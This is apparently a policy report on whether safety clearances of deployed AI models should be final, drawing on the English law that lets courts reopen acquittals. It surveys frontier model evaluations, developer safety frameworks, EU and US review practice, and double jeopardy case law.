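# Reopening the safety clearance of a deployed AI model: the double jeopardy exception of England and Wales as a template

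## What a safety clearance is and who gives one today

A safety clearance is a decision, made by the developer or a public body, that a particular AI model is safe enough to deploy under stated conditions. The decision can rest only on evidence available before release, mostly from tests, and release exposes the model to far more people and far more kinds of use than any test covers. Sometimes evidence turns up later that the clearance was wrong. For example, testers may have missed a dangerous capability that the model always had, or a safeguard that worked in the laboratory may fail in the field. The model has not changed since release, and by now people and businesses depend on it. Should anyone reopen the clearance, and if so, under what conditions?

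Criminal law has long faced a version of this problem. Double jeopardy means being tried twice for the same offence, and the general rule in England and Wales is that an acquittal is final, with two exceptions made by Parliament. Under Part 10 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, the Court of Appeal can order a retrial for a serious offence if there is new and compelling evidence against the acquitted person. The High Court can also quash an acquittal that someone secured by interfering with a juror or a witness. Otherwise the verdict stands, even if the jury plainly misjudged the evidence it heard.

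Nobody seems to have published a proposal to apply double jeopardy law to AI approvals. Writers on AI regulation have more often borrowed from the licensing of medicines. This report's comparison of a clearance to an acquittal has to be tested against how clearances work in practice.

### What goes into a clearance

Clearances matter most for frontier models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* defines these as general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of today's most advanced ones, so the boundary moves with every release. European Union law instead uses a fixed threshold, singling out models whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

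An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Many of the evaluations behind a clearance measure dangerous abilities, so a high score is a cause for concern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on a model it released on 3 September 2026, includes a test of 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Each question offers between four and ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects all the true statements and no false ones. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its warning threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 55.78%.

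A safeguard is a measure that prevents such ability from causing harm. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, run separate software that checks answers as the model produces them, and review accounts with suspicious activity. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes a check that can pause an answer halfway while a larger model checks the conversation to determine whether to withhold the rest. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for jailbreaks that work across many different requests. It also has a standing procedure for reproducing and fixing jailbreaks found later, so it evidently expects some.

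A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A good safety case shows which evidence supports each conclusion, so readers can see which conclusions are in doubt if some of the evidence turns out to be false. A bare list of test results may not show how the developer got from the scores to the decision.

### Developers decide, in Europe as well

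As of December 2026, developers give most clearances themselves. The leading companies write safety frameworks that link levels of dangerous ability to levels of protection, and they publish the results for each model in a system card. OpenAI used its version, the Preparedness Framework, to place Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI placed Astra one level lower, at High, for biology and chemistry, and below High for the ability to improve AI.

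OpenAI released Astra anyway. The framework permits a release at the Critical level if safeguards reduce the risk enough, and OpenAI judged that they did. The clearance therefore depends on both a measurement of ability and a judgement about safeguards, and later evidence could undermine either one. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound, since better prompting or longer runs could bring out more ability than its testers saw. It also reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examined how well people could monitor Astra's reasoning, had limited time and could not complete its tests of the model working as an agent. OpenAI therefore knew of specific gaps in the testing where new evidence might appear when it cleared Astra.

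The obvious weakness is that the same company builds the model, chooses the tests, sets the pass mark and earns the revenue. The European Union has tried to constrain this arrangement while leaving the decision with the developer. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, released by the European Commission in July 2025, sets out how to do this, and regulators presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign the Code's safety chapter must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. They must also write a Model Report for each model, justifying to the EU's AI Office why they found the remaining risks acceptable.

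The developer still chooses how much risk is acceptable, but it must set the level in advance so that it cannot relax its standard just before a launch. This requirement went beyond common practice in mid-2025. CSET pointed to assessments which found that almost no developer had defined an acceptable level of risk. Outsiders can do little to check the result, because companies have to publish only summaries of their Model Reports, and only in limited circumstances. Signatories must repeat the assessment before a significant update and keep monitoring the model after release. The Code also sets out what triggers an update to the Model Report.

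### The American review and the release of GPT-5.6

The United States has no statute of this kind. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, tests models before release under agreements with their developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft and xAI as new partners in May 2026, joining OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agreements date from 2024.

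On 2 June 2026 President Trump added a second layer with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Section 3 directs security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' abilities in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Under Section 3(c), none of this authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

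The order's benchmark covers only cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen falls outside it unless the model is also good at hacking. The framework deals with models before release and has no procedure for those already on the market. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials finished the detailed framework by the August deadline but did not publish it. It was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

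Within weeks of the order, a request to OpenAI raised the question of how voluntary the review is. In late June, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI had been planning an open launch, and its own assessment put Sol, the strongest version, below the Critical level in cybersecurity. The developer's clearance therefore did not settle whether the model would launch openly.

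OpenAI complied, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company described a process in which it shared customers' names and the government gave feedback. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo quoted by Quartz (2026) that the government was approving access "customer by customer". CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, and that night OpenAI announced that it would launch the model publicly on 9 July.

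A White House official rejected that description, telling reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases. The evidence that officials influenced who could use the model during the preview is strong because it comes from OpenAI itself, but only one unnamed source reported a distinct act of approval on 7 July. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since it is quite possible that no official ever signed anything but OpenAI still waited until it was sure nobody in government would object.

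It had reason to wait, because two weeks before the preview the Commerce Department had used export controls against two models from a competitor, Anthropic, which had taken both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline. The design of the order also pushes companies to take part. Reddy points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that a developer can learn whether a classified threshold covers its model only by asking, and that a say in choosing the early partners is commercially valuable. He acknowledges that a company might decline and the framework become irrelevant, but thinks this unlikely after what happened to Anthropic. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, whom Roytburg and Nolan quote, calls the result "a backdoor licensing regime".

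This arrangement is coercive, but the bigger problem for a rule about reopening is how little it leaves on record. An acquittal is a recorded verdict on a stated charge, reached after both sides have presented their evidence, so a later court can compare new evidence with what the first court heard. The GPT-5.6 review produced no published decision, no reasons and no public list of the tests that counted, and the government denies having decided anything. If damaging evidence about GPT-5.6 appeared, the only clearance an outsider could examine would be OpenAI's own.

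Outside auditors may improve the record a little. In early December 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) each agreed with the White House to hire one by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

### Reopening, and re-assessment after a change

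In a reopening, new evidence leads someone to decide again whether a clearance was right, even though the model has not changed. This is easily confused with a re-assessment after a change, which is a new safety decision needed because the model, its tools or its use differs from what the first decision covered.

The change log of the Astra system card has a small example of each. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI corrected the model's published scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had set up the original runs wrongly. The model was the same, but the evidence about it had changed. OpenAI left the release alone, which seems reasonable for that test. Had the mistake affected a measure of hacking ability, the company would have had to reopen the clearance and ask whether it still held. A week later, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run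 on Astra. This new use called for its own assessment even if the earlier one contained no mistakes, because a model that acts around the clock can cause trouble that a model answering questions cannot.

English law draws much the same line. A person acquitted of one burglary can stand trial for another committed the following year without any exception to double jeopardy, because the second charge concerns a different act. Finality, the rule that a decision stands unless a defined exception applies, protects only the question already decided. Even under a strict finality rule, AI developers would still have to re-assess a model after every significant change. The disagreement is about models that have not changed. The leading example is the June action against Fable 5, in which officials restricted the model over a newly reported jailbreak. According to the Cato Institute (2026), Anthropic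 says it had already tested the model with the government and received assurances that it was safe.

There are three main views on what should happen in such a case. One is that a clearance should be final with narrow exceptions, following the English approach, so that developers and users can rely on it and nobody can pressure a company by threatening a second review. Supporters of continuous review see no reason to give the first decision special status. They argue that knowledge about a model keeps growing after release, and that a company that has to retest its product suffers nothing like what a defendant suffers in a second trial. Others put speed first and want government to be able to order a model withdrawn immediately, temporarily or permanently, before anyone has settled what the evidence proves. Some critics of the present system also support some form of this power. The Center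 for American Progress, which condemns the administration's review as licensing in all but name, accepts that Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily, provided that the government discloses the restriction and the courts can review it.

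## How England and Wales reopen an acquittal on new evidence

The English exception for new evidence has existed only since April 2005. It is the model for anyone who wants AI safety clearances to be final, with narrow exceptions. Parts of its wording are surprisingly generous to prosecutors, but the steps around the evidence test do much to keep it narrow.

### The bar on a second trial and how Parliament relaxed it

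At common law, a defendant acquitted of an offence could stop a second prosecution for it by pleading *autrefois acquit* ("formerly acquitted"). A matching plea, *autrefois convict*, protected people already convicted of the offence. With some exceptions, judges also treated a different charge based on the same facts as an abuse of process, according to *Retrial of Serious Offences*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors. Even strong new evidence of guilt did not lift the bar on retrying an acquitted defendant. Before Part 10 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, the only exception to that bar was for interference with jurors or witnesses.

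The case that led to reform began on 22 April 1993, when a group of white youths stabbed Stephen Lawrence, a black eighteen-year-old, to death near a bus stop in south-east London. His parents brought a private prosecution. In April 1996 three suspects, Gary Dobson, Luke Knight and Neil Acourt, stood trial for murder, and the judge ruled that the jury could not hear the identification evidence. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R v Gary Dobson* (2011), too little evidence remained to continue, so the jury acquitted on the judge's direction. The verdicts had the same force as any others, even though no jury had weighed a full case against the three men.

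Public anger at the police investigation led the Home Secretary to set up an inquiry under Sir William Macpherson. His 1999 report was rather tentative on double jeopardy. Macpherson wrote that "in modern conditions such absolute protection may sometimes lead to injustice" and suggested that the Law Commission, the independent body that advises on law reform, or Parliament should look at the question. Other families had been pressing for the same change, many of them for years. ObiterJ (2025), a legal blog, highlights the murder of Julie Hogg on Teesside in 1989, which later became the first case under the new law.

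The Home Secretary referred the double jeopardy rule to the Law Commission in July 1999. By the time the Commission published *Double Jeopardy and Prosecution Appeals* in 2001, supporters of an exception could point to two kinds of case. The first was a hypothetical from a House of Commons committee, in which a blood sample was taken at a murder scene in the early 1980s. Laboratories could not then have identified anyone from it, so a jury might reasonably acquit the suspect. Ten years later, a DNA test on the same sample could show with near certainty that the suspect had been there. The second kind was a confession after acquittal, which several people acquitted of serious offences had reportedly made.

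Human rights law shaped the form of the exception. Article 4 of the Seventh Protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights forbids a state to bring new proceedings for an offence after a final acquittal, but allows it to reopen the old ones in certain circumstances. The United Kingdom had not ratified the protocol, but the Law Commission worked as if it had. The procedure that Parliament eventually adopted fits this distinction, because a prosecutor with new evidence must get a court to quash the acquittal before the person can be tried again.

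The Commission recommended limiting the exception to murder, which it defined to include genocide by killing and, if Parliament created the offence, reckless killing. It also recommended that the exception apply to acquittals that came before the change in the law. Parliament accepted this, but extended the exception far beyond the offences the Commission had proposed.

### Which acquittals qualify

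Section 75 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 limits Part 10 to "qualifying offences", which Schedule 5 lists. The version in the Crown Prosecution Service guidance has 29 entries. They cover murder, attempted murder, soliciting murder, manslaughter, kidnapping, twelve sexual offences, four drug offences (including smuggling Class A drugs such as heroin and cocaine), arson endangering life, two explosives offences, war crimes, hostage-taking, directing a terrorist organisation, and conspiracy to commit any of these.

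The government's explanatory notes to the Criminal Justice Act 2003 justify the list of offences on the grounds that most carry a maximum sentence of life imprisonment and all have a particularly serious impact on the victim or on society. The maximum sentence cannot have been the only test, because robbery also carries life and is not on the list. Parliament judged seriousness offence by offence. An acquittal for robbery or fraud cannot be reopened on new evidence, however strong that evidence is.

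The Commission's version would have allowed reopening only for killings. Parliament's version also includes offences that need not directly harm anyone, such as importing drugs. Both count as "serious cases only", so that phrase gives anyone borrowing the structure very little guidance without a list of the cases it covers.

Part 10 also covers implied acquittals. A jury that acquits someone of murder has usually also acquitted them of manslaughter, because it could have convicted them of that instead. If new evidence later supports manslaughter but not murder, Part 10 allows a retrial for manslaughter. The lesser offence must itself be on the list of qualifying offences.

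### The Director's consent and the single application

Under section 76 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, a prosecutor with a qualifying case needs the written consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the Crown Prosecution Service, before going to court. Any Crown Prosecutor can ordinarily exercise the Director's powers, but Part 10 of the Act makes an exception here. The Director must decide personally, or a nominated deputy must do so when the Director is absent.

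Before consenting to an application, the Director must be satisfied that the evidence appears to be new and compelling and that the application is in the public interest. In practice, the Crown Prosecution Service adds a third condition, that the Court of Appeal will probably agree that a retrial is in the interests of justice. Prosecutors should take the views of the victim or the victim's family into account, but the Director acts for the public, and a family cannot insist on an application. The explanatory notes and the guidance both describe the Director's personal consent as a safeguard, partly against harassment by police or prosecutors who keep returning to a person they failed to convict.

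The Act allows only one application for each acquittal. If the Court of Appeal dismisses it, the prosecutor may try to appeal to the Supreme Court on a point of law of general public importance, but cannot apply again with stronger evidence. A prosecutor with promising but incomplete evidence therefore has a strong reason to wait, because a failed application makes the acquittal permanent. According to the guidance, the rule against double jeopardy can also be lifted only once for each offence, so someone acquitted again at the retrial cannot be tried a third time.

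### What the court decides, and what it leaves to a jury

Under section 77, the Court of Appeal must quash the acquittal and order a retrial if there is new and compelling evidence, as defined in section 78, and a retrial is in the interests of justice under section 79. Otherwise it must dismiss the application. The judges have plenty of room for judgement in deciding whether a retrial is in the interests of justice, but they cannot refuse one after finding that both conditions are met.

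The acquitted person must be told of the application within two days, may attend the hearing and have a lawyer there, and has 28 days to file a response. Where practicable, the prosecutor must hand over the new statements and any unused statement that might undermine the application. The court can order people to produce documents and compel witnesses to attend and answer questions, so it can test the evidence in some depth before any jury is involved.

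An order under section 77 leaves the question of guilt to a new jury. When the Court of Appeal quashed Dobson's acquittal, the Lord Chief Justice stressed that the decision meant "no more than" that a new jury would consider afresh whether Dobson had any criminal involvement. "The presumption of innocence continues to apply," he wrote. The retrial covers the whole case, with both old and new evidence, and jurors are not told that the Court of Appeal found some of the evidence compelling. The court can also restrict press reporting of the application to prevent jurors from learning this.

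After the Court of Appeal orders a retrial, prosecutors have two months to bring the person before the Crown Court to answer the charge. If they miss the deadline and the Court of Appeal has not extended it, the person can ask the court to set the order aside and restore the acquittal. The Crown Court judge can still stop the retrial as an abuse of process, although the Attorney General told Parliament he thought a trial judge was unlikely to depart from the Court of Appeal's view.

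### What counts as new

Under section 78, evidence is "new" if it was not adduced, meaning put before the court, in the proceedings that ended in acquittal. On the wording of the Act, even a statement that was in a police file throughout the first trial is new if nobody presented it.

Read literally, this would let a prosecutor hold back a strong witness at the first trial and use them in a second if the first ended in acquittal. The Act does not expressly forbid this. However, while the bill was going through Parliament, the Attorney General undertook that prosecutors would not base an application on evidence that they had at the first trial and withheld for tactical reasons. The Crown Prosecution Service guidance says that the Director will not treat such evidence as new, and tells prosecutors to find out why it was not used. The policy is sensible, but a promise about officials' conduct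 is weaker protection than a definition in the statute.

Evidence that the first judge excluded is a harder case. Section 78(5) makes it irrelevant whether the evidence would have been admissible in the earlier proceedings. So if the rules of evidence later change, something that everyone in the first courtroom knew about can become "new". Scotland rejected this in its 2011 double jeopardy statute. The New South Wales Bar Association's *Answers to Questions on Notice* (2019), written for an Australian parliamentary committee considering a double jeopardy bill, points out that the Scottish Act expressly rules out evidence that was inadmissible at the original trial and has since become admissible.

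The Bar Association also compares the English word "new" with "fresh", the word in New South Wales law. Evidence is fresh only if nobody presented it to the first court and nobody could have done so with reasonable diligence. Scotland has a similar requirement. Under those laws, evidence that a careful investigator would have found the first time cannot reopen an acquittal. In England and Wales, such evidence can still satisfy section 78, and the court considers the investigator's carelessness later, under section 79, as one factor among several. An English court can therefore reopen an acquittal despite some carelessness by the police if the other considerations are strong enough. The drawback is that an acquitted person cannot be sure in advance that careless police work will protect them.

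The least controversial category is old evidence that can now show something it couldn't before. The guidance gives the example of material that investigators had at the time but whose relevance emerged only through advances in forensic science.

### What counts as compelling

Evidence is compelling under section 78 if it is reliable and substantial, and if it appears highly probative of the case against the acquitted person "in the context of the outstanding issues". The outstanding issues are those that were in dispute at the first trial, so the court has to review what the two sides argued about.

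If the defendant in a rape trial admitted having sex with the complainant but claimed that she consented, a new DNA match cannot be compelling, because it proves something that nobody disputed. The same match could be compelling if the defendant had claimed to be somewhere else. The guidance gives a similar example about arson, in which the defendant accepted at trial that he was present at the fire but denied taking part. Camera footage would add nothing if it merely showed him there, but it might qualify if it were clear enough to show what he was doing.

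The court judges the new evidence on its own strength. According to the explanatory notes to the Criminal Justice Act 2003, Parliament did not intend relatively minor evidence to justify a retrial just because it would have improved the earlier case. Scottish judges must instead ask whether the new evidence substantially strengthens the original case, and whether a reasonable jury hearing the old and new evidence together would have been highly likely to convict. The Scottish approach seems more natural if the aim is to correct wrong verdicts, because whether a verdict was wrong depends on all the evidence. The English approach spares judges from guessing what a jury would have done, and it stops prosecutors from reviving a weak case by adding minor evidence.

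In *R v G (G), B (S)* (2009), Lord Justice Hughes wrote that quashing an acquittal requires new evidence "of the kind which cannot realistically be disputed". If that were the rule, hardly any application against a well-represented defendant would succeed. Two years later, the Dobson case called that standard into question.

The new evidence against Dobson came from a scientific re-examination of a grey bomber jacket and a multi-coloured cardigan. If reliable, it placed him right beside Lawrence during the attack and just after it, and the judges could see no innocent explanation for that. It could not show that he had held the knife, but because the youths had attacked as a group, a jury could find anyone who joined in guilty of murder or manslaughter.

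Dobson's lawyer argued that the traces came from contamination, because poor storage, packaging or transport had brought the clothing into contact with Lawrence's blood and clothes over the years. If so, even flawless science would prove nothing about where Dobson had been. The Court of Appeal held that a realistic defence argument does not by itself block an order. Judges must analyse the argument carefully, and if they then think the evidence is less reliable or less probative than it first appeared, the application fails. But "compelling" does not mean irresistible, and the Act does not require absolute proof. On the judges' reading, Hughes had meant only to emphasise that quashing an acquittal is exceptional and that reliability must be clearly established. After reviewing a large body of evidence, they ordered the retrial. In January 2012 a jury convicted Dobson of murder, along with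 David Norris, a suspect who had not been on trial in 1996.

**Confessions.** William Dunlop was the first person to face a retrial under Part 10. He was tried twice in 1991 for murdering Julie Hogg, and neither jury could agree on a verdict. The Crown then offered no evidence, so he was formally acquitted. He later confessed while in prison for another crime, when the old rule still protected him from a second murder charge, and he pleaded guilty to perjury for lying on oath. The summary of the judgment on Casemine, a legal database, lists his reliance on the old rule among the issues before the Court of Appeal, along with publicity and delay. His argument was fair, because the law had given him every reason to think he could confess without being charged with the murder again. The court still ordered a retrial, and Dunlop pleaded guilty to murder in 2006, as Police Professional's *Criminal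 Justice Act 2003* (2006) reports.

The facts of *R v Miell*, decided soon afterwards, look almost identical. Miell was also acquitted, later confessed, and pleaded guilty to perjury for denying the offence at his trial. The prosecution's argument that the evidence was compelling seemed unanswerable, because at a retrial the law would treat the perjury conviction as proof that he had committed the original offence unless he could prove otherwise.

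The court refused the application. It held that it had to form its own view of the evidence and could not simply adopt the result of the perjury case. The judges found that the confession contained demonstrable untruths and that Miell had since retracted it. It was worse evidence than a different confession, without obvious falsehoods, that the first jury had heard before acquitting him. I find no better illustration in the case law of how the three parts of the test operate separately. A confession is about as probative as evidence can be if it is true, but the court rejected this one because it was not reliable.

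**Accomplices and other witnesses.** In two 2009 cases, the court refused applications that relied on evidence from the acquitted person's former co-defendants. In *R v G (G), B (S)*, the new evidence came from a co-accused whom the first jury had convicted, and the court did not find it reliable. In *R v B (J)*, a jury had acquitted B of serious violence and convicted his two co-defendants. One of them then formally agreed to help the prosecution and gave statements implicating B. The court accepted that this evidence was new, and also substantial, since it placed B at the scene and described what he did. According to Police Professional's *Double jeopardy and informers*, the issue was whether it was highly probative, and the application failed. A detailed account is not enough under Part 10, and there is obvious reason to doubt a convicted accomplice who stands to gain from a deal.

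A witness's changed account can be enough to reopen an acquittal. Robert Rhodes killed his wife Dawn in 2016, and a jury acquitted him in 2017 after he claimed self-defence. A child who had been under ten at the time of the killing had supported his version. In 2021 the child told a friend, then a counsellor, then the police that it was false. The child said Rhodes had planned the killing and had told the child to injure his back so that he would seem to have been attacked. Garden Court North Chambers' *Robert Rhodes avoids whole life term following rare retrial for murder* reports that the Court of Appeal found the child's evidence new and compelling, in what Lord Justice William Davis called a "unique case". The new account directly concerned self-defence, which had been the issue at the first trial. A second jury convicted Rhodes of murder.

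The new evidence need not concern the original crime. The court had accepted this by 2008, in *R v A*, and the retrial of David Smith shows how far this can extend. Smith was acquitted in 1993 of murdering Sarah Crump. As QEB Hollis Whiteman's *Double Jeopardy murder conviction* explains, the later application rested almost entirely on evidence of bad character, chiefly his conviction for murdering another woman in very similar circumstances. Nobody had found a new trace or witness from the Crump killing. The murder he committed after his acquittal changed how a court could read the old evidence, and the jury at the retrial convicted him.

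### The interests of justice

Compelling evidence does not guarantee a retrial. Section 79 directs the court to consider whether a fair trial is now unlikely, how long ago the alleged offence took place, and whether police and prosecutors acted with due diligence and reasonable speed, both before the first trial and since. The court may also consider other factors.

Diligence matters because investigators have less reason to do the job properly the first time if the state can always try again. In the Dobson judgment the Court of Appeal described the danger as "a second bite of the cherry" and held that the court may refuse an application solely because a competent investigation would have produced the evidence for the first trial. The Director applies a version of the same test earlier, consenting only if the prosecution comes with "clean hands". The rule also applies to private prosecutors.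 Dobson was acquitted after a private prosecution that had no realistic prospect of success, and the judges held that this did not entitle them to apply a less stringent test.

The other main argument in that case was about fairness to the defendant. Dobson's lawyer argued that years of hostile publicity, some of it naming suspects as the killers, had made an open-minded jury impossible. This objection is awkward because the cases most likely to attract a long campaign for a retrial are also the ones potential jurors have read most about. The court ordered the retrial and warned the press that further reporting must not put its fairness at risk.

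### Controls on investigating an acquitted person

Part 10 restricts the police well before anyone applies to a court. Under section 85, officers need the Director's written consent before they arrest or question an acquitted person about the offence, search the person or their home or vehicle, seize their property, or take fingerprints or samples. Officers need this consent even if the acquitted person agrees, since they could otherwise use that agreement to get round the rules.

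To obtain consent, a senior officer must already have new evidence or have reasonable grounds to expect that the investigation will produce some. The explanatory notes to the Criminal Justice Act 2003 call this a "trigger", and dissatisfaction with the verdict does not count as one. The Director must also find that the investigation is in the public interest, and can recommend that a different police force carry it out, which is useful when the first force made mistakes.

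Officers need no permission to speak to old and new witnesses, re-examine exhibits, or compare samples with records they already hold. Parliament required permission only for steps that intrude on the acquitted person's life, so a cold-case team can re-test a stored jacket for years without it. This is how forensic cases can arise. If officers needed new evidence before they could re-examine old exhibits, they would rarely find any.

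If waiting would cause substantial and irrevocable damage to the investigation, a superintendent can authorise the intrusive steps, and in extreme cases an officer can act first and seek authorisation afterwards. To arrest the person, police need a magistrate's warrant, which they can get only if they already have new evidence. Once police have charged the person, the Crown Court can hold them in custody for up to 42 days while prosecutors prepare the application, and can extend that period for good cause. An acquitted person can therefore be detained before any court has decided that the evidence is compelling, but only for a limited time and under a judge's control.

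### How often prosecutors have used it

No official total of applications, quashed acquittals and convictions seems to be public. Somebody could presumably compile one, because the Director's private office records each request and the reasons for the decision, according to Crown Prosecution Service guidance. The nearest substitute is a New South Wales Bar Association table of the 17 English decisions on Part 10 that it could locate by mid-2019, a little more than one a year. These include the refusals in *Miell*, *R v G (G), B (S)* and *R v B (J)*, so the number of retrials was lower. As a foreign body, the association may well have missed some decisions.

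Officials also say the power is rarely used. In *Double Jeopardy*, the government's answer to a parliamentary question, Richards (2025) said that the framework "is used very rarely" and that there were no current plans to lower the threshold. After the Rhodes conviction, a prosecutor quoted in the Crown Prosecution Service's *Double jeopardy murderer sentenced to life imprisonment* called such cases "exceptionally rare".

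It is harder to know why applications are rare. Strong new evidence against an acquitted person may not turn up often. The Director may turn away many requests, or police may never make them because they expect a refusal, and the limit of one application encourages prosecutors to hold back doubtful cases. The published judgments can't be used to tell these explanations apart, because they cover only the cases that passed every earlier stage. For the same reason, a success rate calculated from them would be a poor guide to an ordinary request's chances.

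## The case for treating a clearance as final

While designing the exception for new evidence, the Law Commission changed its mind about why acquittals should be final. Its 1999 consultation paper treated finality mainly as a way to spare acquitted people distress, and proposed an exception for any case likely to have led to at least three years in prison. Many of the lawyers and academics who replied thought this undervalued finality. In its 2001 report, the Law Commission agreed and narrowed the proposed exception to murder and a few closely related killings. The arguments that changed its mind are a good starting point for asking whether an AI model's clearance deserves similar protection.

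### Why criminal law protects an acquittal

The consultation paper gave four reasons for the rule against double jeopardy. It spares people the distress of a second trial, reduces the risk of convicting an innocent person, gives police and prosecutors a reason to prepare properly, and lets everyone treat the matter as closed. Parkinson (2003), in *Double Jeopardy Reform*, concludes that only the last is strong enough to count against an exception for new evidence. The distress of a second trial, for example, does not stop courts from holding one when a jury cannot agree.

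By 2001 the Commission thought that finality mattered for its own sake, because people cannot plan their lives freely if they must always allow for another prosecution. That burden falls on far more people than the courts would ever retry, including people whose cases qualify but whom nobody will pursue, and people outside the exception who fear that a government will widen it. Parliament did widen it before it came into force. The Commission therefore weighed the benefit of correcting a few verdicts against the burden on everyone who might worry about a retrial. It also insisted that the limits of any exception be "clear cut and notorious", so that most acquitted people could be sure they were outside it.

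Several respondents were more worried about officials. Anthony Edwards, an experienced criminal solicitor, predicted that some investigators would use a power to reopen cases to intimidate people they suspected but could not convict, often people from disadvantaged and minority groups. Paul Roberts, a legal scholar whom the Commission quotes at length, argued that the rule marks the limits of the state's authority to condemn and punish, and that fairness to the accused does not really explain it. The Scottish Law Commission's *Discussion Paper on Double Jeopardy* (2009) quotes an American version of the idea, Justice Black's opinion that the state "should not be allowed to make repeated attempts to convict an individual".

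The Scottish commissioners also warned that an argument for a legal rule in one country may not hold in another, even between Scotland and England. AI models differ far more from English defendants than Scottish defendants do, so each reason for finality needs testing separately.

### Users, investors and the cost of a second review

The argument that a second trial distresses the accused does not apply to an AI model. The Scottish Law Commission notes that it does not apply even to companies, unless the case accuses their officers personally. But a second review can be a heavy burden on the people around a model.

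A hospital may spend months checking how well a particular model summarises patient records. If that model becomes unavailable overnight, staff have to switch to one that nobody has checked for that job, and patients may end up less safe than before. Investors also need to know what could take a frontier model off the market, because training one costs a great deal before it earns anything. Nuclear licensing rules give operators some protection for this reason. Small developers may need such protection most. The Law Reform Commission of Hong Kong observes that an innocent person may lack the stamina or money to fight a second prosecution. Similarly, a small company may be unable to afford a second review that a large competitor would barely notice.

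English criminal law gives this kind of reliance little weight. The Law Commission thought an employer's reliance on an acquittal might be of only marginal importance, though it gave more weight to the acquitted person's family. Reliance matters much more in civil law, where finality allows people to treat property and other private rights as settled. In the *Ampthill Peerage* case, which the Scottish paper describes, a House of Lords committee refused to reopen a declaration of legitimacy made some fifty years earlier. Blood-typing had since made it possible to test the declaration, but the committee would not have reopened the question even if the science had been conclusive. Lord Wilberforce accepted that in such cases "the certainty of justice prevails over the possibility of truth". Users and investors who want a clearance to be final are asking for something closer to this civil finality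 than to the finality of an acquittal.

However, a mistaken clearance, unlike a mistaken decision about a peerage, exposes the public to harm for as long as the model stays in use. Wider reliance makes this worse, since every hospital that adopts a faulty model puts more patients at risk. Developers also retire old models on their own schedules, so no customer can count on keeping one forever. A supporter of finality could fairly reply that customers can prepare for a retirement announced months ahead, but not for a sudden withdrawal on unclear grounds. That is a good argument for giving notice where it is safe to do so and for publishing the grounds for reopening in advance, but neither requires the clearance to be final.

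Industry has so far asked for something narrower than finality. A draft of the EU's Code of Practice would have required developers to report every six months on their adherence to their safety frameworks and on whether those frameworks were adequate. Microsoft's German subsidiary objected in a paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*. It sent the paper to Germany's economics ministry on 10 February 2025, according to an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (Lobbyregister, 2024). Microsoft argued that a fixed timetable applies regardless of a model's risk and takes engineers away from safety work. It wanted developers to update their Model Reports after "major shifts in a model's risk profile" instead.

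Microsoft does not mention double jeopardy, and its proposal accepts that new evidence should sometimes lead to a new review of a model. The proposal's weak point is the phrase "as deemed necessary", which leaves open who decides whether a shift is major. If the developer decides, it can always call the shift minor.

Twelve European digital associations also called the third draft's reporting duties too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. When the final Code was published in July 2025, Bitkom, the German digital industry association, still wanted less bureaucracy and clearer testing duties. All of these critics have members or products that stand to gain from lighter duties, and Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl have accused large technology companies of setting out to weaken the Code, according to Agence Europe's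 *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*. Microsoft's point about engineers' time is still reasonable, since a routine report can take a lot of work without testing anything new.

### How repeated testing fails a safe model

Repeated trials raise the chance that an innocent person will eventually be convicted. In Parkinson's example, an innocent defendant has a 30% chance of conviction at each trial. If prosecutors can keep trying, the chance of at least one conviction reaches about 75% by the fourth trial. In general, the chance of at least one wrong result in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of a wrong result in each attempt.

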